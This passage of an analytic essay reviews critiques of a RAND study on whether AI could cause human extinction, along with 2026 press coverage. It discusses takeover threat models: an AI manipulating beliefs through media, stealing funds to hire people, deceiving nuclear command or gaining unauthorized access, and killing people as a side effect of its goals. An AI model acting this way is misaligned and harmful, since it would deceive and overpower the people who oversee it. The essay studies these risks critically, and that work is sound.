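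The Existential Risk Observatory published the fullest reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, in June 2025. No well-known skeptic of AI doom seems to have answered Vermeer at similar length, perhaps because skeptics found less to object to in the essay.

### The Observatory's reply

The Observatory complained that Vermeer's team gave no reason why an advanced AI should confine itself to nuclear weapons, disease and heating the climate. It argued that by picking these three, the RAND authors were trying to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than they are, which it called "not exactly a confidence-inspiring methodology". This criticism is fair, and any method the team overlooked could only make extinction easier than Vermeer thinks.

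The Observatory's larger objection was that people who seize power over a territory seldom do it by killing everyone there. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The dead were about one in 7,800 of the population, a proportion that would be about a million people worldwide today. Vermeer's hypothetical disease, by contrast, could kill 99.99 percent of humanity and still fail to cause extinction.

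The Rotterdam example is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, when the German army already held much of the country, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch government escaped to London and stayed in the war, and Allied troops had freed the whole country by May 1945. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, and it would have to keep control permanently. But if it took over the whole world, no allies would be left to free anyone. The Observatory conceded that the Dutch might not have fought especially bravely, but said that history offers many other examples. Rotterdam does show that controlling people takes far fewer deaths than exterminating them, but it doesn't show that an AI could take control.

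The Observatory suggested that an AI might hardly need force. It cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has warned that people will fight wars over illusions and that AI could trap them in new ones. An AI might use social and traditional media to manipulate people's beliefs until they no longer wanted to resist. Or it might steal money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do what it needed. Once in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". The Observatory admitted that this was speculative, and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

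It called the essay's main conclusion "vastly overconfident", but it misquoted that conclusion as "It turns out it is very hard for AI to kill us all". The text public at the time included "though not completely out of the realm of possibility" in the middle of that sentence, which makes it much less confident.

The Observatory preferred the full RAND report, which it found more nuanced and more worrying than the essay. According to the reply, the report described serious risks of an AI deceiving the people who can order a nuclear strike, or gaining unauthorized control of nuclear systems. The report also said that a variety of human groups could plausibly carry out an attack with a new pathogen in the future. The Observatory argued that governments urgently need to manage such risks whether or not they could end in extinction.

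Two of its criticisms seem unfair. It accused the RAND researchers of proposing to "wait and see", but none of the measures Vermeer recommends in the essay, such as reducing nuclear arsenals, involves waiting. It also objected that an AI could simply hire people to spread a disease instead of waiting for capable robots. According to The Sociable's summary, the researchers had allowed for that by saying the AI would need either human assistance or robots. The AI would need robots only once its human helpers started dying too.

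The Observatory, one of the essay's sharpest critics, praised the report for focusing on what AI can do rather than on whether its aims match its makers' intentions. Vermeer had assumed that an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. The Observatory approved of this approach because, once an AI is capable of taking control, misalignment or a malicious person could supply the motive. But it thought the mistakes serious enough to invalidate the conclusion, and it asked RAND to redo the analysis.

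### A demand for a concrete method

A commenter on the reply defended RAND, saying that the team had deliberately chosen a narrow question about techniques that could kill everyone, and that the Observatory was moving the goalposts by bringing in loss of control. The commenter argued that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, so critics should first name a strategy the team had missed. But the commenter didn't agree with RAND on everything, and thought existing drones could probably spread a disease without any great advance in robotics.

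The Observatory answered that loss of control does make killing everyone easier. Whoever rules a population can order one part of it to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under a pretext and then use them on everybody. It said past genocides show that this takes little technology. It added that an AI nobody could remove would not need to hurry, because it would have "billions of years".

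This argument is better than the Rotterdam one because it changes the difficulties that Vermeer describes. People on remote islands are a serious obstacle for an AI that has to find them before its electricity fails, but much less of one if it can spend decades looking while human workers run the power stations. The need for secrecy, which is the main obstacle to heating the climate, would also disappear. But genocides depend on people willing to kill other people, and to cause extinction the AI would eventually have to kill its helpers too. It would then have to manage without any humans, so loss of control only delays that requirement.

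The commenter was still right to ask for specifics, and other writers have supplied some. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how very rapid technological progress might lead to new weapons, such as drones the size of a large beetle that carry poison or explosives. It also considers what would happen to nuclear arsenals if the world's industrial base grew by orders of magnitude. It considers a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely even if countries fired all of today's arsenals, whereas Vermeer expects a nuclear winter but thinks some people would survive it. It considers a catastrophic winter much more likely if countries expanded their arsenals as fast as their industry. Vermeer doesn't discuss what a million warheads could do, though such an industrial boom may never come.

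Other researchers have also found extinction scenarios hard to spell out. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a white paper for Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues suggest two reasons. The many unknowns make it difficult to describe these scenarios clearly, and there may not be many ways to reach extinction. The second reason would support Vermeer, but the first would make the shortage of detailed scenarios only weak evidence of safety.

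### Which objections bear on the essay's conclusion?

The point about Rotterdam mostly addresses a different question from Vermeer's. He asked whether an AI could kill every human being, and humanity would not be extinct if 8 billion people lived under an AI's control. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, which they define as the lasting loss of any meaningful influence over where civilization is going, with no realistic way of getting it back. People could be alive and even prosperous in that condition. Many would consider it nearly as bad as extinction, which is a good reason to study it, but it doesn't show that Vermeer was wrong about extinction. Nor does the Observatory's demand that governments manage nuclear risks, which Vermeer could accept without changing his essay.

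The claim that an AI could take control first and then take its time causing extinction bears on Vermeer's conclusion. His team imagined an AI working against people who could still discover and stop it, and those people are much of the reason the essay calls extinction "very hard." If an AI could take control first, the hard part would be taking control, and neither Vermeer nor the Observatory estimates how hard that is.

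A takeover wouldn't make extinction certain either. If, to use invented numbers, an AI had a 5 percent chance of taking control and a 20 percent chance of killing everyone once it did, the chance of extinction by this path would be 1 percent. The Observatory argues mainly that the chance of a takeover is higher than RAND assumes. It says less about the chance that a takeover would lead to extinction. It writes only that an AI in control could bring about extinction "if desired", and doesn't explain why an AI would desire it.

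### Killing people as a side effect

Many people who worry about misalignment think that an AI could cause human extinction without wanting to. Their best-known illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper clip maximizer, which Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026) retells. Someone instructs a very advanced AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and it eventually turns the whole Earth, and then parts of space, into paper clip factories. The AI has no hostility toward people, but they die because it has used up everything they need to live.

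This conflicts with Vermeer's requirement that an AI "would need to somehow set an objective to cause extinction". The RAND report makes a more limited claim. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, it says extinction would not be plausible in the three scenarios it examined "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". That is reasonable for nuclear weapons and disease, where someone has to go after the survivors. Vermeer's essay presents the aim of extinction as a general requirement, but it doesn't follow that every other way of killing everyone needs the same intention.

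How much the objection matters depends on why the AI is killing people. If it killed them because they could switch it off or interfere with its project, it would have a reason to stop once the survivors were too few and weak to be a threat. A few thousand people on remote islands might live, and Vermeer would count that as a failure to cause extinction. An AI that covered the planet in factories, or changed the atmosphere to suit its machines, would kill the islanders too, without having to look for them.

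Vermeer's requirement that the AI aim for extinction is probably too strong. The AI could instead have an aim that, pursued far enough, would leave people nowhere to live, such as making an unlimited number of paper clips. This side-effect objection makes the motive easier to believe, but an AI that transforms the whole planet needs far more power than one that releases a disease, and people would have to fail to stop a very conspicuous construction project.

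Sienicki and Sienicki take a similar position. They argue that an AI could cause a catastrophe without consciousness, hostility or intention to harm, but they insist that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in many different places and circumstances and some could adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why attempts to intervene would fail and why nobody would survive the resulting disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the whole sequence. Vermeer's team took a similar approach but reached a different view about intention.

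### Reassuring headlines

Press coverage was also thin, and some of it was more reassuring than the research. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* has the headline "AI probably won't kill us all" and describes extinction as "not impossible — but highly unlikely". Vermeer instead called it "hard", and his team declined to estimate a probability. A hard task can still be likely to succeed if someone capable enough keeps trying. The article also lists climate change among the unlikely routes and calls pandemics the bigger threat, but in the RAND report, the only true extinction threat was heating the climate with powerful gases.

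ConsumerAffairs attributes several quotations to Vermeer that appear in neither known wording of the essay. It says he "wrote" that "We started with the idea that AI couldn't kill us all", and called the problem of reaching isolated communities "a real hurdle". These look like paraphrases that someone put in quotation marks, and most of them are close to what he meant. The exception is a quotation about the four capabilities an AI would need, in which he supposedly says that "those capabilities are being developed, even if unintentionally". In the essay, Vermeer writes only that it is plausible someone could create an AI with all of them. He does say that developers are working on more autonomous AI and have seen it scheme and deceive, but he doesn't say that they are building an AI that could survive without people.

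The Sociable's article sounds more alarming, with a headline about war games and wiping out humanity, but its summary is similar. It says AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, and much of the danger would come from human "naivete, and/or stupidity".

### September 2026

Interest in how AI might kill everyone revived more than a year later, for reasons unrelated to the essay. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Forlini (2026) reported two days later that the post had more than 150 million views.

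Klare (2026) recounts in *How AI Could Kill Us All* that politicians reacted quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders told a conference on 14 September that "when you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes". On the same day, President Trump called the talk of danger a hoax. A Democrat and a Republican in the House had introduced a Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest AI companies to be able to quickly disable systems that act recklessly.

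The disagreement was still partly about what "doom" means. Axios noted that some people use the word for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. It also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who had given his own estimate of the odds of doom, saying that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Vermeer's team had distrusted such forecasts as a basis for policy from the start.

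Some skeptics thought the numbers were irrelevant. In October, Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had set the terms of the debate and that critics should challenge its framing. That complaint fits AI companies better than it fits Vermeer, who doesn't work for one and started out skeptical. But he did accept the framing for the sake of analysis when he imagined a "superevil AI" and calculated what it could do.

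The RAND report was useful to journalists because it described specific scenarios, which Coxon had admitted were "very difficult to convey". On 23 September the Associated Press reporters Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan used it in a guide to the best-known scenarios, which ABC News published as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). They reported RAND's conclusion that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems had strict safeguards, but that this might change if governments brought AI into launch decisions or an AI gained unauthorized access. On disease, they noted that RAND still pictured humans, not an autonomous AI, carrying out an attack.

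The reporters left out Vermeer's main reason for thinking nuclear war wouldn't cause extinction. He argues that some people would survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon. Without that argument, a reader who knows that safeguards can fail might come away more worried than the RAND team was. The Claims Journal version also includes a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster but would not come close to causing extinction.

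The reporters also quoted a skeptic, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks. "These arguments just don't really hold water," he said. He called them science fiction and said they helped AI companies recruit certain kinds of people. He was talking about doomsday arguments in general, not about Vermeer, who had also doubted them at first.
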